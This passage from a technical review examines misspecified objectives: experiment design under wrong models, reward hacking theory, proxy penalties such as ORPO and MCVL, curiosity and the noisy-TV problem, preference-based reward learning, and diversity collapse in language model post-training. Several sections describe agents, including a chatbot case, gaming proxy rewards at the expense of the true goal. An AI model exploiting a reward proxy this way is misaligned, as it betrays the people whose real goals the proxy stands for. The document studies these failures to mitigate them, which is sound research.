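|---|---|---|
| One at each site | ½ ln 4 = 0.693 | ½ ln 3.19 = 0.580 |
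| Two at site 1 | ½ ln 3 = 0.549 | ½ ln 3 = 0.549 |

The scientist expects visiting both sites to yield an extra 0.144 nats, but it yields only 0.031, which is 79% less. Visiting both is still the right choice if reaching the second site takes no time. But if the journey takes as long as one reading, the scientist could instead take three readings at site 1, which yield ½ ln 4 = 0.693 nats. The scientist thinks the two plans are equally good, but staying at site 1 yields 0.113 nats more.

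The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the sites are independent and the scientist assumes a correlation of 0.9. With the same travel time, staying at site 1 now looks better under the model. After many readings there, the model predicts the level at site 2 as 0.9 times the level at site 1 (both measured from their averages), with a variance of 0.19, but the true mean squared error is 1.81. Ignoring the data and guessing the average would have been better, with a mean squared error of 1. Only a visit to site 2 could reveal this, and under the assumed correlation the visit doesn't seem worth the travel time.

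The same could happen in the tree survey of Mutný and colleagues. Their method assumes that the similarity between sectors is known. If tree numbers also depended on something the model left out, such as how salty the soil is, two hillsides with the same slope and altitude could have very different numbers of trees, but the drone would get little extra reward for visiting the second after the first.

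### Active learning bias

Machine learning methods that select their own training data are called active learning. When the model is misspecified, the selected data can lead to worse predictions than random data, an effect called active learning bias. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) looked for this effect in 1,000 simulated experiments with 100 readings each. The true function was always quadratic, and the learner either measured at random points or chose points to maximise information gain.

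Maximising information gain led to good predictions sooner than random sampling when the learner fitted a quadratic or cubic curve, though random sampling eventually caught up. When the learner fitted a straight line, it led to worse predictions than random sampling, and the gap was larger when the true curve was further from any straight line.

Sloman and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated psychology experiment where people accepted or refused gambles. The learner assumed expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice. Choosing informative gambles sped up learning when the simulated people followed that theory, but gave worse predictions than choosing gambles at random when they followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. Psychologists use such methods to measure traits like risk-taking, so a biased estimate could affect decisions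 about a particular person.

The effect does not need much data. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, fitted a straight line to a mild curve, 1 + 2x − 0.5x², using only ten readings between −4 and 4. Over 20 runs, maximising information gain again did worse than random sampling. To explain such results, they split the average squared error into three terms:

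E[(f̂ − f\*)²] = E[(f̄ − f\*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f\*)(f̂ − f̄)]

Here f\* is the truth, f̄ is the best prediction the model allows and f̂ is the fitted prediction. The averages are taken over the points where the scientist will need predictions. In the x² example, the terms are 0.089, 0.444 and 0, which add up to 0.533. The first is the error from using a straight line at all, and the second comes from measuring only at the ends. The third shows whether the two errors tend to reinforce or offset each other.

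All of these experiments were simulations, which let the researchers compare predictions with a known truth. They show that the bias can be large, but not how often it occurs in real laboratories. An automated laboratory, where a program selects each experiment and updates the model, could be especially vulnerable because it may run without anyone looking at the data. If the program alerted a person only when residuals were large, it would never do so in the x² example.

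### Readings reserved for checking

The simplest remedy is to take some readings that the design criterion would not choose. In the x² example, the scientist could spread a share of the readings evenly over the range and take the rest at the two ends. The table shows the average squared error of the fitted line when there are many readings. The last column shows how much worse this design does if the truth is a straight line.

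| Share spread evenly | Average squared error if the truth is x² | Variance of the slope, relative to measuring only the ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.533 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.373 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 0.200 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 0.089 | 3 |

The error falls even if the scientist keeps the straight line. More importantly, the readings in the middle show that a line is wrong, so the scientist can replace it.

If the scientist suspects a simple curve, a few readings at the centre are enough to detect it. If the scientist takes 20 readings with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, four at the centre and eight at each end, the difference between the average centre reading and the line through the ends has a standard error of 0.28. The true difference of 1 is 3.6 times as large, so it should be easy to detect. The variance of the estimated slope is 25% higher than if all 20 readings were split between the ends.

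A check at the centre can still miss other curves. If the true function is x³, readings at −1, 0 and 1 all lie on a straight line, but the line is off by up to 0.385 between those points.

Tang and colleagues build the check into the design criterion. Their first method multiplies the information gain of a reading by a factor that is higher when the measured points resemble the places where predictions are needed. It beat random sampling and ordinary information gain in the test with the mild curve. A second method also favours places where the fitted model's predictions differ from those of another model, which is trained to fit the data while differing from the first. This second method did best in the main comparisons, which also covered locating signal sources and modelling drug concentrations.

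The theory behind the second method is less convincing than these results. The method is supposed to find places where the two errors reinforce each other, so that a reading there corrects the fit. But the proof uses only the size of the disagreement between predictions, which doesn't show which side the truth is on. For a straight-line model, the third term of the error is always zero, so the improvement in that test must come from the second term. Both methods require the scientist to know in advance where predictions will be needed, and with some settings they did worse than random sampling.

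### Several candidate models

An experimenter who can name a rival model can take readings where the two models' predictions differ. In the x² example, the flat line and the curve both predict 1 at the ends, so a reading there gives no information about which is right. At the centre, the line predicts 1 and the curve predicts 0. If the two models are equally likely beforehand, an accurate reading at the centre gives almost ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats of information about which is right.

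However, readings at the centre give no information about the slope, so the criterion must also reward information about the parameters. The discovery system from *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, described earlier, does this by adding the two kinds of information together.

The scientist could instead use a larger model with an x² term. Under the D criterion, a third of the readings then go at each of −1, 0 and 1, which is enough to detect the curve. If the truth is a straight line, the variance of the slope is 50% higher than with readings only at the ends. The x³ curve would still go unnoticed, because the larger model has no x³ term and x³ equals x at all three points.

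Some methods treat the model's error as another unknown to measure. *Bayesian experimental design* (2026) adds a neural network that corrects a physical model, then chooses some readings to estimate the physical parameters and others to train the correction. *Hyper-differential sensitivity analysis with respect to model discrepancy* (2026) uses an imperfect model to find the best solution to a design problem, and selects data that reduce uncertainty about the model's error near the current best solution. This saves effort, but the error may remain unknown where a better solution could lie.

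Huan and colleagues call methods that rely on building a better statistical model "at best a partial solution", because in many situations the experimenter may be unable to build one. They also describe using a realistic model to simulate the readings and a simpler one to calculate how useful those readings are. This helps when the realistic model is too complicated to use for the whole calculation.

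### Robust criteria

Robust criteria try to protect the experimenter without requiring a specific alternative. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* treats the problem as a game in which an adversary may alter the assumed data-generating process, up to a fixed limit. The experimenter chooses the design with the best worst-case information gain. The solution depends on a number α between 0 and 1, and the experimenter updates beliefs by the rule

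new belief ∝ prior × likelihood^α

At α = 1 this is Bayes' rule. Lower values reduce the influence of the data, and as α approaches 0, so does the value of every experiment.

For a Gaussian quantity with variance v, the robust information gain from one reading is ½ ln(1 + αv/σ²), the same as if the noise variance were σ²/α. With v = σ² = 1 and α = ½, the gain is 0.203 nats instead of 0.347. But in the straight-line model, assuming more noise doesn't change the best places to measure. For any α, the robust design still takes every reading at the ends, so it can't detect an x² term.

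Sloman and colleagues had found something similar by assuming more noise directly. Raising the assumed standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 removed the bias in their straight-line simulations. The bias also almost disappeared when they kept the original measurement points and changed only the noise assumption, so the benefit came from less confident predictions rather than better data. However, the experimenter can then draw only weaker conclusions from the same number of readings.

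The maximin paper also reports 10,000 simulated A/B tests, in which an experimenter divides 100 subjects between two options and estimates the success rate of each. The results varied more than the model assumed. Reducing α from 1 to 0.147 cut the average error from 0.106 to 0.071. But the number of subjects who received option A fell from 41 to zero, so the estimate for A came entirely from the prior. This is an odd way to compare two options, though it may reduce the average error if the prior is good.

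The experimenter has to choose α before seeing the data, and a low value can make the design too cautious. Huan and colleagues note that how far to let the adversary depart from the assumed model is an open question. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) considers a narrower problem, the worst case over priors close to the assumed one. Designing for that worst case helps when the prior is wrong, but not when the assumed shape of the curve is wrong.

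Another family of methods replaces the likelihood with a loss function that is less sensitive to errors in the model. *Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree, 2023) develops a framework for choosing experiments with such loss functions. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) uses the same loss function to choose readings as it does to update beliefs. The main version of the method gives less weight to readings far from the current prediction.

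In one test, the experimenter takes a single blood sample from each of five patients to learn how a drug's concentration changes over time. The table shows the difference between the predicted and true distributions of readings, averaged over 100 simulations. Lower values are better. In the last column, each reading has a 50% chance of being corrupted.

| Choice of sampling times | Updating | Model correct | Corrupted readings |
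|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.111 | 0.516 |
| Random | Robust | 0.432 | 0.424 |
| Standard | Robust | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| Robust | Robust | 0.348 | 0.367 |

Corrupted readings affect the robust method much less than the standard method, but the robust method's error is three times as large when the model is correct. About four fifths of its advantage with corrupted readings comes from the updating rule, and the rest comes from better sampling times. The advantage also depends on the measure used, since the standard method had the lower root mean squared error even with corrupted readings (1.92 against 3.03). Barlas and colleagues put more weight on the measure in the table because it compares whole distributions.

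Robustness to corrupted readings can also make a wrong model harder to detect. If the scientist in the x² example finally took a reading at the centre, it would be far from the model's confident prediction of 1, and a robust method could discount it as an outlier. Barlas and colleagues saw a related problem in a straight-line test where the prior was poor but the model was otherwise correct. An earlier weighting rule became strict too quickly and treated good readings as outliers. Its error was 0.94, compared with 0.13 for the standard method. Their own rule, which becomes strict more gradually, reduced the error to 0.08, but the experimenter has to choose three extra settings.

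## Proxy objectives written by hand or learned from people

In experiment design, the statistical model supplies the score. For most other goals, a designer has to write the score by hand or fit it to people's judgements. Both methods produce a proxy, and a good optimiser will exploit any difference between the proxy and the goal.

### Proxies that rank policies the wrong way round

Reward hacking means doing well on a proxy in a way that does badly on the real goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a property of a pair of rewards. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂ its expected return under the proxy. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

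J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true one.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, but hackable if the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic 90% of the time has a return of 0.9 under both rewards, while always cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

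Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the agent can freely vary its action probabilities, even within a small range, then two additive rewards that never conflict must rank all policies identically, unless one gives every policy the same score. Restricting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't help.

The toy survey shows why. Its true rewards per step were 6 for the forest, 3 for the meadow and 1 for the marsh. If the designer leaves out the marsh, the proxy rewards are 6, 3 and 0. On a long flight, the drone could move 18% of its total time out of the meadow, with 8% going to the forest and 10% to the marsh. This would raise the true reward per step by 0.04 but lower the proxy by 0.06. The opposite shift would raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

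The proof relies on returns being linear in visit counts, so each return changes at the same rate in a given direction from any starting point. If two rewards are not equivalent, the return from one rises in some direction while the other falls or stays level. If the other stays level, tilting the direction slightly makes it fall while the first still rises. Even a tiny range of policies therefore contains two that the rewards rank in opposite order.

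With a finite list of policies, a proxy can rank policies differently from the true reward without ever conflicting with it, as with the robot that always cleans a fixed set of rooms. Skalse and colleagues stated that if at least two policies on the list have different visit counts, every true reward has such a proxy that doesn't score all policies the same. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any reward that distinguishes between them either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it. A proxy that simplifies the true reward, by turning some of its preferences into ties and changing nothing else, exists only under further conditions.

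### Hacking when the score is not additive

Skalse and colleagues consider only rewards that depend only on the current step. Part of their theory extends to trajectory-level rewards, because the expected reward is linear in the probabilities of the trajectories. Their simplest proof works unchanged if the agent may choose between policies at random before it starts.

For instance, suppose the true score is the number of different nests the toy drone sees, and the proxy again ignores the marsh.

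| Policy | True score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Hover over the forest 95% of the time, otherwise stay in the meadow | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Tour all three areas 90% of the time, otherwise stay in the meadow | 9.3 | 8.4 |

The proxy gives hovering a higher score than the tour, although the tour is better. Scoring whole runs removes the incentive to count the same nests twice, but the proxy can still leave something out.

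General-utility objectives can be curved functions of the visitation distribution d, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* replaces the linear argument with one about gradients. Two scores conflict if some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. This step applies to any smooth function of d, but the conclusion that only equivalent rewards are unhackable no longer holds. For example, if the true objective is f(d), the proxy min(f(d), c) never conflicts with it, even though the proxy treats every policy that scores above c as equally good.

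This is not a practical method, because a designer who knew f well enough to cap it would hardly need a proxy. The cap must also apply to a policy's average score rather than to each run. Suppose one policy always scores 5 and another scores 12 half the time and 0 otherwise. Their true averages are 5 and 6, but capping each run at 5 changes them to 5 and 2.5, which reverses the ranking.

How much does hackability matter in practice? Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a conflict even if the difference is tiny or if training would never find the policies involved. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance ε for a related problem, in which the reward is right but the simulator is wrong. It ignores a conflict unless both gaps between the two policies exceed ε. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the simulator's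 transition probabilities are wrong by at most δ (in total variation distance), no larger conflict can occur up to an effective horizon of

H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ]

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is 11 steps. Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate increases the number of steps to only 101.

### Penalties for unfamiliar states

A designer may only need the trained policy to beat a policy that already works. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition of hackability to a set of two policies, the trained one and a reference. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their theory in *Correlated Proxies* on such a comparison. They call a reward an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy yields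 a lower true reward than the base policy does.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" describes a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow. The true reward is based on total commuting time, and the proxy uses average speed. With ordinary drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But self-driving cars optimised for the proxy block the on-ramps, which speeds up the highway and leaves everyone on the ramps stuck.

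The correlation fails in states that the base policy rarely visits, so Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the agent for going there. Their algorithm, ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization), maximises

J(π, proxy) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy, and χ² measures how far the new visitation distribution d is from the base policy's distribution d₀:

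χ² = Σ d(s, a)²/d₀(s, a) − 1

The penalty turns an additive proxy into a general-utility objective, because the amount it subtracts for a visit depends on how often the agent makes that visit. The new objective is concave, so the guarantees for convex reinforcement learning can apply.

A simplified version of the traffic problem has three conditions: slow traffic, smooth traffic and blocked ramps. Let the proxy rewards be 0, 1 and 1.2 and the true rewards 0, 1 and −1. The base policy spends 50%, 49% and 1% of its time in these conditions, which gives r = 0.91 and λ = 0.21. Suppose the agent can choose any mixture of the three conditions.

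| Behaviour | Proxy reward | √χ² | Penalised score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.502 | 0 | 0.502 | 0.48 |
| Always smooth traffic | 1 | 1.02 | 0.786 | 1 |
| 97% smooth traffic, 3% blocked ramps | 1.006 | 1.01 | 0.795 | 0.94 |
| Always blocked ramps | 1.2 | 9.95 | −0.887 | −1 |

The agent blocks the ramps all the time without the penalty. With the penalty, the best mixture still blocks them about 3% of the time, three times as often as the base policy, but the true reward almost doubles.

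Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true reward improves whenever the proxy's gain, in standard deviations, exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²). They compared penalties in five environments, with five training runs per setting. The table gives median true rewards, and higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
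| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

The KL penalty, which is standard in language model training, compares the probabilities of actions. It did not help with insulin dosing, because giving slightly less insulin at every step keeps the actions similar but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, penalising changes in actions is equivalent to penalising changes in the states visited. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

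The penalty prevented hacking in all five environments, but sometimes it also prevented most of the possible improvement. It achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the insulin task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. Both figures are for the best penalty weight. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that choosing the weight this way requires the true reward, which a designer doesn't have.

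Liu and colleagues instead maximise the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. If g is the proxy's gain in standard deviations, the worst-case improvement is

r·g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Subtracting g² makes the penalty smaller when the proxy accounts for the change in behaviour. In the simplified traffic problem, the formula guarantees that always choosing smooth traffic improves the true reward by at least 0.80 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees 0.62, and the actual improvement is 1.00.

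Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO still visited states that the base policy never reached. ORPO uses a neural network to estimate the ratio of d to d₀, and the original version trained that network too little. More training reduced these visits. Their own method had better worst-case scores than ORPO, but it was designed to maximise the quantity those scores measure. The scores also exclude runs that reached states the base policy never visited, where the worst case has no limit. The designer still has to choose r, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

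### Harm that a visitation penalty cannot detect

The guarantees above assume that the true reward is additive. As Mutti and colleagues showed, the average distribution d does not capture differences between single runs. Suppose a base policy leaves every patient's glucose outside the healthy range 5% of the time, while a new policy keeps 95% of patients always in range and leaves the other 5% always out of range. If the policies otherwise visit the same states and take the same actions equally often, χ² is zero and the proxy return is unchanged, however much worse the new policy is for the patients who are always out of range. To detect this, the penalty would have to compare distributions of whole runs.

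Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, argue that staying close to a reference policy also holds back legitimate improvement. Their method, MCVL, checks new experience before learning from it:

1. The agent compares each reward with its own prediction and runs the check only if they differ enough.
2. It makes two copies of itself and trains one with the new experience and one without.
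3. It scores both copies by its current estimate of the reward.
4. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

In one test, an agent should push a box up, but a faulty tile gives 5 points, which creates an incentive to push the box down. The agent first learns in a version without the faulty tile, so its current estimate favours moving the box up, and it rejects the experience of stepping on the tile.

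MCVL did about as well as training on the true reward in four grid worlds and three robot simulations, with ten training runs each. But freezing the reward estimate after the initial training worked as well in five of these seven environments, so the clean initial data seems to explain much of MCVL's success. In a test that penalises an agent for taking a forbidden shortcut, MCVL also detected hacking less consistently when the number of supervisors on screen rose from one to ten, although this changed only the agent's observations.

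### Curiosity about noise

Designers often add a novelty bonus to encourage exploration. The bonus is non-additive because it depends on what the agent has already seen. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for visiting places where its predictions are wrong. As its predictions about a place improve, the reward there shrinks and the agent moves on.

Rewarding an agent for its prediction error fails if some errors can't shrink. Suppose one room has a television that shows 0 or 1 at random. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5. In another room, the agent's error starts at 1 and halves with each visit. After two visits, the error there is 0.25, which is less than the television's 0.5, so the agent goes to the television and stays. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

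An agent rewarded for unpredictable observations can get stuck watching a television that shows only random noise. Information gain avoids this problem by subtracting the unpredictability that comes from noise, so the television's gain is zero. A curious agent has to estimate from experience how much to subtract.

Bhaskara and Wang (*Curiosity-Critic*, 2026) train a second network to predict the error that will remain after learning, and subtract this from the current error. In the example, the agent then earns nothing for the television and still earns 0.25 for the other room. They argue that predicting the size of an error is easier than predicting the next state, so this network can guide exploration early. In a grid world with random and learnable areas, their agent learned a more accurate model, and learned it faster, than agents that used prediction error, visit counts or another common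 novelty bonus.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward an agent for the fall in its model's prediction error after each update. Under simplifying assumptions, including Gaussian noise, they prove that this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and is otherwise at least a constant times the gain. This bound allows a large reward when the gain is small, so it does not support their description of the reward as rising and falling with information gain.

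Noise can also distort measures of exploration. In an experiment in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with a novelty bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with a noisy TV as a goal-directed agent did. Adding the TV lowered the novelty-bonus agent's success rate by about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-directed agent. But the novelty-bonus agent visited 91% of all states and the goal-directed agent only 36%, because each different TV output counted as a new state.

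State entropy has the same weakness. The average state distribution has an entropy of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats if the agent watches a television with 1,000 equally likely pictures, but only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats if it divides its time evenly between ten quiet rooms. A designer who uses coverage or entropy therefore has to leave irrelevant details out of the state.

### A constraint that is really a price

The safe-exploration score of De Santi and colleagues adds a constant C to the area covered if a run avoids every unsafe state. The score therefore penalizes entering unsafe states, but doesn't prohibit it as a safety constraint would.

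Suppose the bonus C is 20, and a detour adds 5 units of area but has a 20% chance of taking the drone through an unsafe state, which would lose the bonus. The expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is less than the 5 gained, so a perfect optimiser takes the detour. In general, it accepts a probability p of losing the bonus whenever the extra area is greater than pC.

In a deterministic environment, like the one in their test, p is either 0 or 1, so C works as a constraint if it is larger than any possible gain in area and a safe run exists. This no longer holds when transitions are random. If the total area is at most 100 and the designer wants the agent to refuse even a 0.1% risk, C must be at least 100,000. The agent will then also give up the whole survey to avoid a slightly larger risk.

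The bonus is also all-or-nothing, so each additional risk reduces the expected bonus by less than the one before. Suppose there are several detours, each worth 3.5 units and carrying an independent 20% risk.

| Number of detours | Extra area | Chance of losing the bonus | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 20% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 36% | 7.2 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 49% | 9.8 |

The agent refuses one or two detours but accepts three. Once it has entered an unsafe state, further unsafe visits add no penalty, so it can ignore safety for the rest of the run. A penalty of 20 for each unsafe visit would prevent both effects here, but the agent could still trade safety for enough reward. To limit risk directly, the designer can cap the probability of an unsafe run and let the algorithm adjust the penalty, as in the earlier wildlife survey. The cap holds only on average over runs. A strict "safety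 first" rule requires the two-number reward of Shakerinava and colleagues.

### Fitting a sum to comparisons

A designer can also learn a score from people instead of writing one by hand. Commonly, a person watches two short runs and picks the better one, and a program fits a reward to many such choices. Subramani and colleagues point out that many of these methods assume an additive objective, because the learned model assigns a number to each step. One of their examples is a 2017 experiment in which Paul Christiano and colleagues used this kind of model to train a simulated robot to do backflips.

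The usual model of the person's choice is

P(run 1 preferred to run 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the learned rewards along the runs. Suppose someone always prefers a run that includes both A and B to one that repeats either place. No fixed rewards a and b can represent this preference, but the program will still return its best fit. A choice of AB over AA pushes b above a, and a choice of AB over BB pushes a above b. With equal numbers of both comparisons, the best fit is a = b, and the model predicts that the person is indifferent between all the runs. Collecting more data doesn't change this.

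If the numbers are unequal, the result is worse. Suppose 70% of the comparisons are between AB and AA and 30% are between AB and BB. The best fit is now b − a = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so the learned reward ranks BB first. An agent trained on it will choose BB, which the person never chose. The model also predicts 70% of the person's choices correctly, which could seem acceptable to a designer who expects noisy answers. But the person was consistent, and the ranking came entirely from how often the designer showed each pair.

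### Learning scores for whole runs

The designer can instead fit a score to the whole run. In the example, adding a bonus w for runs that include both places is enough. With a = b and w = 3, the model predicts a 95% chance that the person prefers AB to either alternative.

Deciding which combinations to include is difficult because no one can collect enough comparisons to score every sequence separately. With ten places, a weight for each place and each pair of places needs only 55 numbers, but limiting the model to single places and pairs can be wrong. Suppose three stops reveal the same 10 hectares. A pairwise model that adds 10 hectares for each stop and subtracts the overlap of each pair gives 30 − 30 = 0, although the true coverage is 10.

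Neural networks with memory remove the need to list the combinations. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) fits such models to scores for complete runs. The model learns what to remember, and its memory can become part of the agent's state. But it can learn only from combinations that appear in the data, and an optimiser will search for others. Skalse and colleagues consider learned rewards almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to train a policy that people validate before use.

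People can also give one judgement at the end of each run, such as "good" or "bad". *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) proves that an agent can learn efficiently from such labels if their probability depends on known features of the run. But each label carries little information. If people approve of one type of run 60% of the time and another 50% of the time, a designer needs about 200 labels for each type before the difference is twice its standard error.

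Even a perfect ranking of runs doesn't show how much better one run is than another, which the agent needs to know when outcomes are random. For example, a person may prefer seeing 10 nests to seeing 9, and 9 to 3, but this doesn't determine whether they would prefer a guaranteed 9 to an even chance of 10 or 3. The formula above infers the size of the gap between two runs from how often people pick each one. If they pick the better run 73% of the time, the gap is 1. But people might choose inconsistently because the two runs look alike on video, not because they are almost equally good. Asking people to choose between gambles would measure the gaps more directly.

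### Judging decisions instead of results

Short clips cause another problem, because a clip may end before the benefit of a good decision appears. Suppose the toy drone has counted the meadow and the forest and has two moves left. In one clip it stays over the forest, and in another it flies back to the meadow. Neither clip includes a new nest, but a person who knows about the marsh will prefer the second. A model that explains choices by the rewards within each clip has to assign a reward to returning to the meadow itself. On a long flight, the drone could collect that reward repeatedly by going back and forth.

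*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people compare clips by regret, meaning how much the decisions in each clip reduce the best total still achievable. Staying over the forest lowers the best possible total from 10 nests to 9, so its regret is 1, while returning to the meadow has a regret of 0. This difference explains the person's choice without assuming a reward for returning.

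Knox and colleagues prove that a learner given unlimited preferences based on regret can recover a reward equivalent to the one that generated them. This is not always possible when the preferences are based on summed rewards. In their experiments, regret also predicted people's preferences better than summed rewards did.

The regret model still needs memory. If the state is only the current place and a and b are fixed, the regret of a run is again a sum of fixed numbers, so it can't represent the preference for including both places. Adding the visited places to the state solves this but makes regret hard to compute. The learner needs the best achievable score for every candidate reward, and Prajapat and colleagues' hardness result means that no fast algorithm can reliably approximate this for scores with diminishing returns. The model also assumes that the person watching knows the best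 continuation.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a goal that would explain a set of demonstrations. Suppose an expert always spends half the time in A and half in B. If only fixed rewards are allowed, the only explanation is equal rewards, a = b, and an agent maximizing those rewards has no reason to copy the expert.

A learner that allows general-utility objectives has the opposite problem, because too many goals fit the expert's behaviour. If p is the share of time the expert spends in A, an even split maximises both the entropy of the two shares and −2(p − ½)². Watching the expert for longer in the same environment can't show which of these goals it is pursuing.

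Changing the incentives can distinguish the two goals. Suppose a known reward of 3 for each step in A is added to the expert's original goal. An expert who values entropy will then choose p = 1/(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.95 and still visit B about 5% of the time, while an expert with the squared goal will stay in A permanently. The learner therefore needs to see how the expert trades the goal against something else, which recorded demonstrations may not show.

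The designer also needs to know whether the expert cares about single runs or their average. An expert who alternates between A and B in every run might want variety within each run, or might only want an even split overall. Comparing single runs can't reveal a preference about the average, because a single run doesn't show the average. The designer would have to ask people to compare batches of runs, which takes the people more time.

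The same limit applies to training chatbots. The learned reward usually scores one complete response to one prompt, so the score can depend on how well the sentences in that response work together. But training averages the scores of separate responses, so ten copies of a good answer score as much as ten different answers of the same quality.

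## Diversity objectives in language model training

Someone who asks a chatbot for ten story titles wants ten different ones, but scoring each title separately does not reward variety. The designer can instead use a set-level reward, which scores all the answers to a prompt together, so the value of each answer depends on the others.

A drone can remember which areas it has visited, but a language model usually generates each answer without access to the others. It must then rely on randomness to vary its answers, like the two drones without a radio, which could spread out only by tossing coins.

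### Evidence that training narrows outputs

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed this process in Olmo 3, a family of open models. They had 13 versions write 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the average distance between embeddings.

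Post-training had up to three stages. In fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. Reinforcement learning (RL) then rewards good answers. The table shows how much each stage changed diversity, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
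| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

By another measure, 16 answers from the base model amounted to about 3.4 distinct answers, and 16 from the final models to about 1.8. The vocabulary stayed varied, so the answers expressed much the same content in different words.

Fine-tuning, which uses no reward, caused most of the loss of diversity in the Think version, so replacing rewards on single answers may leave much of that loss in place. Karouzos and colleagues link the early loss to the training examples, which came from only two other models. RL mattered more on some tasks. In the Instruct version, RL removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

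Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a programming test and 83% on an instruction-following test. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that answers become more varied as base models get larger, but less varied as post-trained models do. More post-training examples reduced diversity further.

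RL can narrow a model's outputs because small differences in reward have large effects on probability. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image generators, restates the standard result that, with a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but the reward model mistakenly scores one 0.2 higher. With β = 0.05, that answer ends up e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely as the other.

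### Two tries at an uncertain answer

Suppose exactly one of two answers is right, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A model that gives A with probability q succeeds on a single try with probability 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q). This is linear in q, so the model should always answer A.

With two independent tries, it fails only if both miss. Its chance of success is

0.6 × [1 − (1 − q)²] + 0.4 × [1 − q²]

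which is highest at q = 0.6.

| Behaviour | Success with one try | Success with two tries |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A half the time | 0.50 | 0.75 |
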